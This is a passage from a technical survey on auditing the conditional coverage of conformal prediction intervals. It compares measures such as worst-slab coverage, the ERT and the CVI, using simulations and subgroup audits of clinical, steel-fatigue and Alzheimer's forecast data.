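Severe failures can be detected with few cases. With only 15 high-risk patients, an exact test has an 89 per cent chance of detecting that their coverage is 54 rather than 90 per cent. Moderate failures take many more, because halving the shortfall roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. If the clinic samples at random, it needs about 3,160 patients in all to get 316 high-risk ones. Comparing two groups takes more still, because both coverage figures are uncertain. The formula that Singh and colleagues give requires about 680 cases in each group to distinguish 85 per cent coverage from 90 per cent.

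Combining characteristics soon makes it impractical to collect that many cases for every group. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Auditing every group with 316 cases each would require about 819,000 people, spread evenly across the groups.

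When data are scarce, the verdict on a group depends heavily on what is presumed before the test. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an optimist, who presumes that a model performs well enough in every group until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes that it doesn't. If 41 of 50 intervals contain the true value, the data neither rule out 90 per cent coverage nor confirm it, so the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist doesn't. The optimist's rule is lenient towards the groups about which least is known. For example, a group of ten passes if seven intervals contain the true value. The pessimist's rule needs a margin, because intervals with exactly 90 per cent coverage will hardly ever pass a demand for proof of at least 90 per cent, however large the sample. If the true coverage is 90 per cent, about 280 cases will usually be enough to confirm that it is above 85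 per cent (one-sided 5 per cent test, 80 per cent power).

### Many groups at once

Suppose the clinic divides 1,000 test patients into 20 groups of 50, and true coverage is exactly 90 per cent in every group. The lowest observed coverage among the 20 groups will still be about 82 per cent, or 41 of 50 patients. That looks poor for a single group chosen beforehand, but chance alone produces it in the worst of 20. There is also a 39 per cent chance that at least one group has a confidence interval entirely below 90 per cent.

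The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of groups, so with 20 groups each test runs at the 0.25 per cent level instead of 5 per cent. A group of 50 cases then fails only if 37 or fewer of its intervals (74 per cent) contain the outcome. Distinguishing 85 per cent coverage from 90 per cent now takes about 580 cases per group. The correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because a sample that by chance has low coverage for patients under 25 often has low coverage for women under 25 too.

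Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, take the overlap into account by using the bootstrap to find a lower bound for every group at once. Write s for the standard deviation of the hits (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) over the whole test set, and π for a group's share of it. For groups with at least one per cent of the cases, their method amounts to this:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement.
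2. For every group, compute how far coverage in the new set exceeds coverage in the original, in units of s/√π. Keep the largest of these values.
3. Repeat this, say, 500 times, and call the 95th percentile of the largest values t.
4. Subtract t × s/√π from each group's observed coverage.

In large samples, all the bounds hold at once with 95 per cent probability. Because t comes from the largest deviation in any group, singling out the worst group requires no further correction. Cherian and Candès applied the method to simulated data with a single feature between 0 and 5, and checked 1,275 overlapping ranges of it. With 95 per cent confidence, coverage was at least 80.2 per cent in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0 per cent in every range of length 2. With few test cases, the bounds hold somewhat less often than stated. At a nominal 90 per cent and with 100 cases, they all held in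 only 81.5 per cent of trials.

A lower bound is used to certify that a group is adequately covered. Cherian and Candès apply a looser standard to raising an alarm about a group, since a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, for example to 10 per cent. The auditor computes a p-value for each group, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.1 × k divided by the number of groups. The auditor then raises an alarm for every group up to that position.

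When the auditor does not know beforehand which groups to check, they can search one half of the test data for badly covered groups, for instance with a regression tree, and test those groups on the other half. The data are split because the hits and misses used for the test must not influence the choice of groups.

### Summary measures

When there are many groups or interval methods to compare, researchers usually condense the table to a single number. In the formulas below, C_g is the observed coverage in group g, m_g is the number of test cases in that group, m is the total number of test cases, and G is the number of groups. L is the width of an interval, Z is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and "Abs" means the absolute value.

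| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group coverage | smallest C_g | How low is coverage in the worst group? |
| Average coverage gap | (1/G) × sum of abs(C_g − (1 − α)) | How far is a typical group from the nominal level? |
| Weighted coverage gap | sum of (m_g/m) × abs(C_g − (1 − α)) | How far from the nominal level is the group of a typical patient? |
| Coverage by interval size | smallest C_g, with groups defined by L | Are short intervals as reliable as long ones? |
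| Worst-slab coverage | smallest coverage among cases with a ≤ v·x ≤ b | Does coverage drop in some band of some combination of features? |
| Correlation | abs(Cov(L, Z)) / √(Var(L) Var(Z)) | Do hits become steadily more or less common as intervals widen? |
| HSIC | √HSIC(L, Z) | Do the widths of hits and misses differ in any way? |

Worst-group coverage at the clinic is 54 per cent. The weakness of this measure is that the lowest of many noisy estimates is low even when every group's true coverage meets the target.

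The average coverage gap counts each group equally. At the clinic it is (4 + 36)/2 = 20 percentage points, while the weighted version is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2 points. Chance inflates both, because random deviations in either direction increase the total. In the example of 20 sound groups of 50, where the true gap is zero, the average gap will be about 3.3 points. When there are no natural groups, auditors often use a clustering algorithm to group patients with similar features. The result then also depends on how well the clusters separate well-covered from badly covered patients.

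Grouping by interval size avoids having to choose among many features. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) does this on the grounds that the size of a prediction set indicates how uncertain the model is. Reporting coverage for each size group is often more useful than reporting only the lowest, because a user may act only on intervals of certain sizes. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) compares medical imaging methods, one of which had much more even coverage across interval lengths than another. The less even method still did very well on intervals no longer than 0.05, the only ones that matter if the user acts only on intervals that short.

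This measure would show no problem with coverage at the clinic. Every patient's interval is plus or minus 9.2 mmHg, so all patients fall into one size group, which has 90 per cent coverage.

Correlation and HSIC share that blind spot. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021) proposed both measures in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*. They observed that if every profile has the same coverage, a patient's profile doesn't help predict whether her interval will miss. The width of a frozen interval depends only on the profile, so width and hits must then be independent. Dependence between them is therefore evidence of uneven coverage.

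Correlation captures only a steady trend. If the shortest and the longest intervals both miss too often, it can be zero. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, is zero only if width and hits are fully independent. It relies on a function, called a kernel, that measures how similar two widths are. For hits and misses, HSIC is proportional to

(average similarity of two hits) + (average similarity of two misses) − 2 × (average similarity of a hit and a miss),

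which is zero when the widths of hits and misses have the same distribution.

*Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes* (2022) notes that zero correlation between an interval's width and whether it contains the true value is necessary for perfect conditional coverage but not sufficient, and independence isn't sufficient either. If routine and high-risk patients receive the same mixture of widths, width and coverage can be independent even though one group has far lower coverage. If every interval has the same width, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

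Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi introduced worst-slab coverage in *Knowing what you know* (2020). It searches the features directly for groups of patients with low coverage. A direction v gives each feature a weight and so reduces a patient's profile to one number, such as 0.6 × age + 0.8 × symptom score, with both features on a common scale. A slab contains all patients for whom this number lies between a and b. Cauchois and colleagues draw 1,000 random directions and, for each one, find the slab with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a share δ of the test cases, such as a fifth. The worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found across all directions.

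This is again the minimum of a great many noisy figures. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, with high probability, observed and true coverage differ in every slab by at most about a constant times

√(min(d, log M) × log n / (δn)),

where d is the number of features, M the number of directions and n the number of test cases. For five features, 1,000 directions, 1,000 cases and slabs of at least a tenth, the root is already 59 percentage points, so the bound gives no useful assurance at that size. Feldman and colleagues report the difference between worst-slab and marginal coverage instead, so that a method can't improve its result just by widening every interval. The difference inherits the downward bias. An auditor can remove the bias by finding the worst slab in one half of the data and measuring its coverage in the other.

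Grouping by outcome, as some authors do, needs care because intervals with the right coverage for every profile can still miss every case of a rare outcome. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) shows that low coverage in a group of extreme outcomes can therefore look like a failure of feature-conditional coverage where there is none. Coverage by outcome still matters when the classes themselves matter. In the imaging comparison, one method with a 95 per cent target covered only about 93 per cent of the images that showed a pathology, and a missed detection may do more harm than a false alarm.

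### Predicting the misses

The measure that Braun and colleagues propose starts from a question that needs no groups: can anyone predict which intervals will miss? If coverage is 90 per cent for every profile, the best possible forecast is a 90 per cent chance of a hit for each patient, and no use of the features can improve on it. Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), is the amount by which a classifier beats that constant forecast. The calculation has four steps:

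1. Label each test case with Z = 1 for a hit and Z = 0 for a miss.
2. Divide the test cases at random into, say, five parts.
3. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict Z from the features, and use it to forecast the probability of a hit, h(x), for the cases in the part left out.
4. For each case, subtract the loss of the forecast h(x) from the loss of the constant forecast 1 − α. The average over all cases is the ERT.

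The loss must be proper, which means that nobody can expect a lower loss by forecasting anything other than the true probability. Different proper losses turn the ERT into different measures of distance. Write p(x) for the true coverage at profile x:

| Version | Loss for forecast h and result Z | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | sign(h − (1 − α)) × (1 − α − Z) | average absolute difference between p(x) and 1 − α |
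| L₂ | (Z − h)² | average squared difference |
| KL | minus the logarithm of the probability that h gave to the result | average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between probabilities |

Braun and colleagues recommend the L₁ version as the default. Only the sign of h − (1 − α) enters its loss, so the classifier merely has to place each patient on the right side of 90 per cent. The constant forecast has a loss of zero, and each case contributes one of four amounts:

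| Classifier's forecast | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage above 90 per cent | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Coverage below 90 per cent | −0.1 | +0.9 |

For example, a classifier might learn to forecast high coverage for routine patients and low coverage for high-risk ones. In a test set of 1,000 patients in the clinic's usual proportions, the routine patients have 846 hits and 54 misses, which contribute 84.6 − 48.6 = 36. The high-risk patients have 54 hits and 46 misses, which contribute −5.4 + 41.4 = 36. Dividing the total of 72 by 1,000 gives 0.072, or an average difference of 7.2 percentage points. The weighted coverage gap gave the same result, but this method doesn't require anyone to specify the groups.

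A worse classifier would give a lower ERT. If it identifies only half of the high-risk patients and classifies the others as routine, the 50 it misclassifies contribute −18 instead of +18, and the ERT falls to 3.6 points. On average over new cases, the ERT is a lower bound on the true gap, whichever classifier is used. An ERT near zero may mean that coverage is even, or that the classifier was too weak or the test set too small to find the pattern.

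The ERT differs from the weighted coverage gap in using cross-validation. The gap uses the same patients to estimate each group's coverage and to measure its distance from 90 per cent, so it counts noise as uneven coverage. The ERT trains a classifier on four fifths of the patients and tests it on the remaining fifth. A chance pattern learned in training does not improve the classifier's predictions on the test patients, and the ERT can even be negative.

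The lower bound applies to the classifier's expected performance, which an estimate from a finite test set may exceed. With 1,000 patients, the standard error in the clinic example is about 0.9 percentage points. ERT can also be positive when coverage is even. If the calibration draw left every patient with 88.5 per cent coverage, a good classifier would forecast coverage below 90 per cent for all of them, and the L₁ version of ERT would be 1.5 points. To isolate the unevenness, one can compare the classifier with the observed overall coverage instead of the nominal level.

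Braun and colleagues also split the ERT into undercoverage and overcoverage. For the undercoverage part, they replace every forecast above 1 − α with 1 − α itself, so that only forecasts below 1 − α can contribute. For the overcoverage part, they replace every forecast below 1 − α instead. In the clinic, each L₁ part is 3.6 points. The two L₁ parts must be equal whenever marginal coverage is exactly on target, because the excess in some profiles then balances the shortfall in others. The squared version is more informative here. Its total is 0.0144, of which 0.0130 is undercoverage, so nine tenths of the total comes from the high-risk tenth of patients.

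Any classifier can be used, but a better one raises the lower bound. For tabular data, Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees. In their comparison, it recovered about twice as much of the L₁ gap as dividing the features into clusters. A clinic could also use the forecasts h(x) directly, by leaving the high-risk patient's interval as it is and telling her that its estimated coverage is 54 per cent.

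### The Conditional Validity Index

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier to predict hits, but use its forecasts differently. They build the intervals on one half of the data and fit the classifier on the other half. They then adjust its forecasts so that they agree with observed frequencies, and average the results over five random splits. Their Conditional Validity Index (CVI) is

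CVI = average over the evaluation cases of abs(h(x) − (1 − α)).

The CVI estimates the same quantity as the L₁ version of the ERT, the average distance between true coverage and the nominal level. It is computed directly from the classifier's forecasts of coverage, while the ERT scores those forecasts against hits and misses that weren't used to train the classifier. If true coverage equals the nominal 90 per cent everywhere but the forecasts are off by three points on average, the CVI is three points and the ERT is zero on average. So the CVI isn't a lower bound on that distance. Zhou and colleagues prove that it converges to the true value as the data grow, provided that the classifier's forecasts converge to the true coverage at every profile and that the coverage itself stabilises as the training set grows.

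The ERT, as described above, tests one set of frozen intervals, while the CVI is meant to evaluate a method of constructing intervals, averaged over the training sets it might have been given. Zhou and colleagues use the CVI to choose between methods, then refit the chosen one on all the data.

The index can be broken down into an undercoverage part and an overcoverage part. The undercoverage part averages the shortfall below 1 − α over all cases, counting cases without a shortfall as zero, and the overcoverage part does the same for the excess. Two further figures measure how common and how severe undercoverage is: the share of cases with a forecast below the nominal level (less a small tolerance), and the average shortfall among those cases. With perfect forecasts at the clinic, the undercoverage part is 3.6 points, because a tenth of patients have an average shortfall of 36 points. The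 same 3.6 points could come from 90 per cent of patients having a shortfall of four points each, which would call for a different remedy.

Zhou and colleagues plot the forecasts in order from lowest to highest. If coverage were perfectly even, the curve would be a flat line at 90 per cent. The clinic's curve would stay at 54 per cent for the first tenth of patients, then jump to 94 per cent. The area between the curve and the 90 per cent line is the CVI.

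### Missing features and missing outcomes

All of these measures depend on the recorded features. Suppose one patient in ten takes a second medicine that interferes with the drug. Coverage is 54 per cent for those who take it and 94 per cent for everyone else, but the clinic has no record of the medicine, and its use is unrelated to any recorded feature. Every recorded profile then contains the same mixture of patients and has 90 per cent coverage. Worst-slab coverage would differ from 90 per cent only by chance, and the ERT would be zero for the best possible classifier. The intervals satisfy feature-conditional coverage for the recorded features, but coverage is still only 54 per cent for a patient who knows that she takes the medicine.

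The clinic can find this group only by asking about the medicine, because more data of the same kind won't reveal it. As Cherian and Candès point out, the groups in an audit may depend on features that the prediction model doesn't use, so the clinic can collect information from the test patients that it never collected from the training patients. Errors in the records can hide part of a failure. If a fifth of the patients recorded as high-risk are really routine, the high-risk group's coverage appears to be 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 94 = 62 per cent instead of 54.

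Outcomes can be missing too, and a case without an outcome is neither a hit nor a miss. Suppose 100 high-risk patients receive an interval, 50 return to have their blood pressure measured, and 45 of those are hits, so the observed coverage is 90 per cent. Coverage for the whole group would be 45 per cent if all the absent patients were misses and 95 per cent if all were hits. A larger sample with the same rate of return doesn't narrow this range. Narrowing it requires an assumption about the absent patients, such as that they resemble those who returned, which is doubtful if people stay away because the drug failed or made them ill. Singh and colleagues list such selective responses among the biases of an audit. They also list a subtler bias, that the outcome the auditors measure may be defined differently from the outcome the model predicts. If the model predicts readings taken at home and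 the auditors use readings taken by a doctor, the audit checks the intervals against a quantity they weren't computed for.

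## Simulations in which the true coverage is known

An audit of real patients can't show whether a diagnostic is correct. Each patient has only one outcome, which her interval either contains or misses, so nobody observes how often the interval would cover the outcomes of a thousand patients exactly like her. If two diagnostics disagree about the same intervals, real data can't show which is closer to the true coverage.

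In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution of outcomes at every profile and can therefore calculate the true coverage. If outcomes at a profile are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an interval from a to b covers them with probability Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When there is no convenient formula, the researcher can draw a thousand outcomes for the same profile and count how many fall inside the interval, which gives the coverage to within about two percentage points.

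### One relevant feature among eight

Braun and colleagues simulated cases with eight features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcomes are normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 + |x₁| + x₁², which depends on only one feature, x₁. The standard deviation is therefore five times as large at either end of x₁'s range as in the middle.

They applied each diagnostic to two sets of 90 per cent intervals. The constant-width intervals come from split conformal prediction with 3,000 calibration cases. Their half-width of about 2.4 gives 90 per cent coverage on average, but coverage is nearly 100 per cent in the middle of x₁ and about 66 per cent at the ends. The ideal intervals use the true 5th and 95th percentiles, so their half-width varies from 0.8 to 4.1 and every profile has 90 per cent coverage. Their average half-width is 2.2, slightly less than that of the constant-width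 intervals, so in this population somebody who knows the noise distribution can achieve the same coverage for every profile without wider intervals on average.

With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 0.098 | 0 |
| ERT (L₁) | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average coverage gap between clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage in the worst cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 |
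| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Correlation of width and hits | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| HSIC | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Only the ERT, which measures how well a classifier predicts the misses, separated the two cases clearly. A classifier can learn from the hits and misses that x₁ matters and the other features don't. For the ideal intervals, the ERT had a standard deviation of 0.009, so an ERT of 0.01 from a single check is not evidence of uneven coverage.

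The average coverage gap failed because of how the clusters were formed. The clustering algorithm weights all eight features equally, so each cluster mixes cases from the middle and the ends of x₁, and coverage in every cluster is close to 90 per cent. Braun and colleagues set the number of clusters to roughly the fourth root of the number of test cases, which is about six here. With 250 cases in each cluster, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.015, so neither 0.016 nor 0.014 is evidence of uneven coverage. Even with 5,000 test cases, the measure hardly distinguished the two sets of intervals. It works much better when the clusters are formed from only one feature.

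Worst-slab coverage, the lowest coverage in any band of any combination of features, had the opposite problem of indicating poor coverage where there was none. For the constant-width intervals it was 0.740, which is about right, since true coverage in the top tenth of x₁ is about 72 per cent. For the ideal intervals it was 0.790, although true coverage is 0.90 in every slab. In a single slab of 150 cases chosen beforehand, the chance of coverage that low would be less than one in ten thousand. But worst-slab coverage is the minimum over a great many slabs, and more features mean more directions in which a slab can have low coverage by chance. Braun and colleagues confirmed this by drawing hits at random with a probability of 80 per cent, regardless of the features, and finding that average worst-slab coverage fell as the number of features grew. In the main experiment, the false alarm persisted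 even with 50,000 test cases.

To see how low worst-slab coverage falls by chance, an auditor can shuffle the hits and misses among the test cases and repeat the search for the worst slab.

Correlation and HSIC can't detect failures of conditional coverage when all the intervals have the same width. Grouping cases by outcome indicated a problem with both sets of intervals because of the extreme outcomes.

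The noise in this experiment changes smoothly, which makes it easier to learn. In a harder version, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 in ten narrow strips of x₁, which contain a fifth of the cases, and 0.5 everywhere else. Intervals of constant width cover about 98 per cent of outcomes between the strips and 57 per cent inside them. With 3,000 test cases, the LightGBM classifier's estimates followed these drops in coverage, but the estimates from the clusters missed them.

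### The choice of classifier

The ERT depends on the classifier, so Braun and colleagues compared several on eight real data sets, again with constant-width 90 per cent intervals. Two of the classifiers, TabICL and RealTabPFN, were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. They take a new table's labelled cases as input and make predictions without further training.

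The true gap is unknown on real data. For each data set, the researchers therefore took the largest ERT that any classifier found with any number of test cases as 100 per cent, and averaged each classifier's share of it over all test sizes:

| Classifier | Share of L₁ gap | Share of squared gap | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 72.7 per cent | 54.0 per cent | 16.0 (graphics processor) |
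| RealTabPFN | 72.1 per cent | 49.7 per cent | 9.2 (graphics processor) |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 70.3 per cent | 49.0 per cent | 20.2 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 68.9 per cent | 46.4 per cent | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3 per cent | 36.9 per cent | 4.4 |
| Clusters | 33.7 per cent | 10.5 per cent | 0.2 |

Even the best classifier averages only 73 per cent, partly because the average includes small test sets, from which every classifier learns less. Since the ERT is on average a lower bound, a classifier that gives a higher estimate is probably closer to the truth. The stronger classifiers differ little on the L₁ version and more on the squared version, which requires accurate probabilities.

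The choice of loss can also reverse a ranking of interval methods. Braun and colleagues compared two ways of building prediction sets on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The individual threshold includes every category whose predicted probability exceeds a set value. The cumulative threshold adds categories, most probable first, until their probabilities sum to a set value. The individual threshold scored better under L₁ (0.007 against 0.041) but worse under KL (0.409 against 0.191). Braun and colleagues attribute this to empty prediction sets, which never contain the right answer and which the individual threshold produces more often. With a 90 per cent target, a case with zero coverage counts nine times as much as one with 80 per cent coverage under L₁, but about fifty times as much under KL. A user who considers empty sets especially harmful would prefer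 the KL ranking.

### Ranking interval methods with the CVI

Zhou and colleagues tested whether their Conditional Validity Index (CVI) can rank interval methods correctly. The CVI is the average distance between the coverage a classifier predicts and the nominal level. They generated 2,000 cases with ten features, built intervals with nine methods on one half, and trained the classifier on the other. To find the true ranking, they refitted each method on all 2,000 cases and calculated its exact coverage at 2,000 new sets of feature values.

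| Simulated population | Rank agreement | Share of the three best methods found |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, constant normal noise | 0.90 | 58 per cent |
| Nonlinear, heavy-tailed noise | 0.78 | 74 per cent |
| Linear, noise depends on one feature | 0.90 | 92 per cent |
| Dependent features, varying heavy-tailed noise | 0.80 | 67 per cent |

Rank agreement is 1 when every pair of methods is in the right order. Pairs with a larger difference in true gap count for more, and a score of 0.90 means that correctly ordered pairs carry 95 per cent of the total weight. Three methods picked at random would include, on average, one of the best three.

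The 58 per cent for constant noise is less worrying because several methods are about equally good there, so their order hardly matters. But a ranking test is easier to pass than the test of the ERT against a known gap. If classifier errors raised the CVI by three points for every method, the ranking would still be correct even though every value was wrong. Zhou and colleagues also compared the estimated distribution of coverage with the true one, and the two were close in the nonlinear population.

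Logistic regression, a linear classifier, ranked the methods poorly in the nonlinear population. A linear classifier can fail because its forecast can only rise or fall steadily along a feature. In the experiment with x₁, coverage is low at both ends and high in the middle, so such a forecast does no better than a constant. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing among several flexible classifiers and suggest a minimum of about 800 cases for ordinary regression problems.

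They also simulated populations with up to 200 features, only one of which affects the noise. With 50 features, the estimated coverage was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. But they fitted the coverage curve to the relevant feature alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether a classifier could find that feature among 200. It does show that coverage can be a simple function even when the outcome is hard to predict.

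### Many outcomes for the same case

Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the gap between actual coverage and 95 per cent directly, without a classifier. They used nine simulated populations, including some with abrupt steps, skewed noise or outcomes with two peaks. For each of 256 test cases, they drew 1,000 outcomes and calculated the percentage that fell inside the 95 per cent prediction set. They then averaged the absolute difference between that percentage and 95 per cent over the cases.

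The predictions came from two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. Four methods turned them into calibrated prediction sets, using 512 labelled cases as input to the model and 1,024 for calibration. An uncalibrated method used all 1,536 cases as input. The gaps below are averages over the nine populations, in percentage points. The last column gives the total length of the sets, excluding any space between their pieces, in a population whose outcome distribution has two well-separated peaks.

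| Method | Gap with TabPFN | Gap with TabICL | Length with two peaks (TabPFN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcomes, uncalibrated | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Most likely outcomes, calibrated | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Narrowest of 100 equally likely slices, calibrated | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Quantile regression, calibrated | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Shortest single interval, calibrated | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Perfectly even coverage would still give a measured gap of about 0.8 points, because the number of draws is limited and the calibration sample may be unrepresentative by chance. The gap barely differs among the four calibrated methods, and changing the prediction model affects it more than changing the method. The lengths of the methods' prediction sets can differ a great deal. When the outcome distribution has two peaks, a single interval has to include the empty stretch between them. A set made of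 separate pieces can leave that stretch out, with about the same coverage at less than half the length. The method based on slices was less dependable. In one population with a single peak, its sets were about ten times as long as those made of the most likely outcomes, because the outermost slices were very wide.

Calibration reduced the gap mostly by correcting a general shortfall in coverage. In one population with ten features, the uncalibrated TabPFN sets had an average gap of 6.9 points, and their overall coverage was 6.8 points too low. Almost all cases needed larger sets, and a check of marginal coverage would have shown this without the diagnostics above.

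Adding calibration data doesn't make coverage more even. Park and colleagues also varied how they divided the 1,536 cases between training the model and calibration. When they increased the calibration cases from 307 to 1,024, leaving fewer for training, the error in overall coverage fell in all 18 combinations of population and model. But the average gap between true coverage at each profile and 95 per cent rose in 14 of them, usually slightly. Calibration sets the general level of coverage, while the model had less data from which to learn where the noise is large.

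### Which intervals come closest, and at what width

The studies agree that when the noise varies, intervals whose width follows it have more even coverage than intervals of constant width. They don't agree on the best way to vary the width. The broadest comparison comes from Braun and colleagues, who applied 13 methods to real data, so its gaps are ERT estimates rather than true values. Averaging their results over the six data sets with a single numerical outcome gives, for six of the methods:

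| Method | Estimated gap (percentage points) | Width relative to constant-width intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Quantile regression, calibrated | 5.4 | 0.97 |
| Same density cutoff for every case | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| Most likely outcomes, calibrated | 4.2 | 1.12 |
| C-PCP (built from simulated outcomes) | 3.7 | 1.29 |
| Errors scaled by predicted spread | 2.8 | 0.99 |

The scaled-error method divides each calibration error by the spread that a model predicts for that case, then multiplies the resulting q by the new case's predicted spread. It had the smallest average gap with almost no extra width, although other methods did better on three of the six data sets. Braun and colleagues conclude that more even coverage often comes with larger prediction sets, which was true of C-PCP but not of scaled errors, at least for single outcomes.

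The density cutoff shows why the shortest intervals don't have the most even coverage. It includes every outcome whose predicted density exceeds a common threshold, so it shortens intervals by reducing coverage where outcomes are widely spread. These cases, such as the clinic's high-risk patients, are the hardest to predict.

On bicycle rental data, calibrated quantile regression did better than scaled errors on the CVI of Zhou and colleagues, and constant width did worst. The table has the first two in the opposite order. Quantile regression and scaled errors both depend on how well a model learns the spread of outcomes, so their order can change with the data and the model. A clinic would have to compare them on its own patients.

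### Tests by the measures' own developers

Braun and colleagues, who developed the ERT, and Zhou and colleagues, who developed the CVI, each designed the simulations that test their own measure. Neither group included the other's measure in its comparison. Running both on the ideal intervals would show how much forecast errors inflate the CVI in practice.

Most of the simulated noise patterns are also simple and often depend on only one or two features. A pattern that depends on many features at once would take more data to learn. All the diagnostics had access to every feature that affects the noise. If x₁ were missing from the test data, like the medicine the clinic didn't record, the best possible classifier would have an ERT of about zero, although the true gap would still be 9.8 points.

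## Audits of subgroups in medical, chemical and engineering data

Audits of stored data show how much coverage varies among real patients, molecules and steels. In the audits below, calibration and test cases come from the same data set, so the marginal guarantee should hold. If a group's coverage is still too low to be explained by chance, either the same interval width was used for unlike cases, or the group had too few calibration cases of its own.

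### One width for unequal errors

The steel data on which *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* compared seven interval methods are the clearest example of the first problem. They contain 437 steels with fatigue strengths between 225 and 1,190 megapascals (MPa). Each of the 50 random splits set aside about 87 steels for calibration and as many for testing. The groups are four bands of predicted strength, with about 22 test steels in each. An engineer knows the predicted strength before testing a steel, so this is a grouping by feature. At the 90 per cent level, five of the methods gave:

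| Method | Coverage, three weaker bands | Coverage, strongest band | Width, strongest band | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 97 to 98 per cent | 75.8 per cent | 97.9 MPa | 97.9 MPa |
| Errors scaled by predicted size | 90 to 94 per cent | 87.2 per cent | 169.5 MPa | 95.0 MPa |
| Group-wise calibration | 92 to 94 per cent | 93.5 per cent | 200.5 MPa | 106.5 MPa |
| Quantile regression, calibrated | 91 to 99 per cent | 81.6 per cent | 341.9 MPa | 200.3 MPa |
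| Gaussian process | 90 to 97 per cent | 73.9 per cent | 89.1 MPa | 72.8 MPa |

When all intervals had the same width, about three quarters of all misses fell in the strongest band. As with the clinic's high-risk patients, errors for these steels are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa against 15.7 MPa for the other steels. Their average is −0.1 MPa, so the model doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate these steels. The band holds only about 110 different steels, which recur across the 50 splits, so another batch could give a noticeably different figure.

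Scaling the errors widened the intervals for the strongest steels and narrowed them for the weaker ones, making them slightly narrower on average. Group-wise calibration raised coverage in the strongest band above 90 per cent but made the intervals 9 per cent wider overall. Calibrated quantile regression did worse than either method, although its interval widths also vary. It extends both ends of every interval by the same amount, 21.8 MPa on average, which was too much in the middle of the range and too little at the top.

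### High-risk patients in Alzheimer's forecasts

Both problems appear in the audit by Zhong and colleagues, whose forecasts of Alzheimer's markers had good coverage overall but too little among patients at high genetic or clinical risk. The audit used two cohorts, ADNI (400 subjects, 26 markers) and OASIS-3 (658 subjects, seven markers). It also used two forecasting models, a neural network that describes gradual change over time and a "flow" model that learns the joint distribution of all the markers. Before looking at coverage, the researchers chose one group for each of nine attributes in ADNI and eight in OASIS-3, usually the group at highest risk. They checked these 17 groups with both models at two nominal levels, for a total of 68 combinations.

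Their abstract states that population-level bands undercovered the high-risk group in 57 of the 68 combinations. In the detailed results, however, bands with one calibration for everybody undercovered in only 44 per cent, or about 30, and bands calibrated within each group undercovered in 71 per cent, or about 48. The body of the paper attributes the 57 failures to "a standard recipe", but the number is consistent with a count of combinations in which at least one of the two methods undercovered.

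The next table gives results for ADNI with the flow model at the 90 per cent level. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The exact binomial confidence intervals treat visits as independent, but a patient can contribute up to three, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

| Group | Test visits | Shared band (95 per cent confidence interval) | Group-wise band | Repaired band | Relative width of repaired band |
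|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7 per cent (73 to 95) | 55.6 per cent | 91.1 per cent | 1.6 |
| Severe symptoms (dementia rating above 4) | 40 | 82.5 per cent (67 to 93) | 77.5 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 2.1 |
| Low score on a cognitive test | 45 | 88.9 per cent (76 to 96) | 71.1 per cent | 88.9 per cent | 1.6 |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1 per cent (78 to 96) | 70.9 per cent | 90.9 per cent | 1.2 |
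| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4 per cent (77 to 92) | 89.3 per cent | 93.2 per cent | 1.4 |
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1 per cent (88 to 99) | 81.5 per cent | 95.1 per cent | 1.0 |

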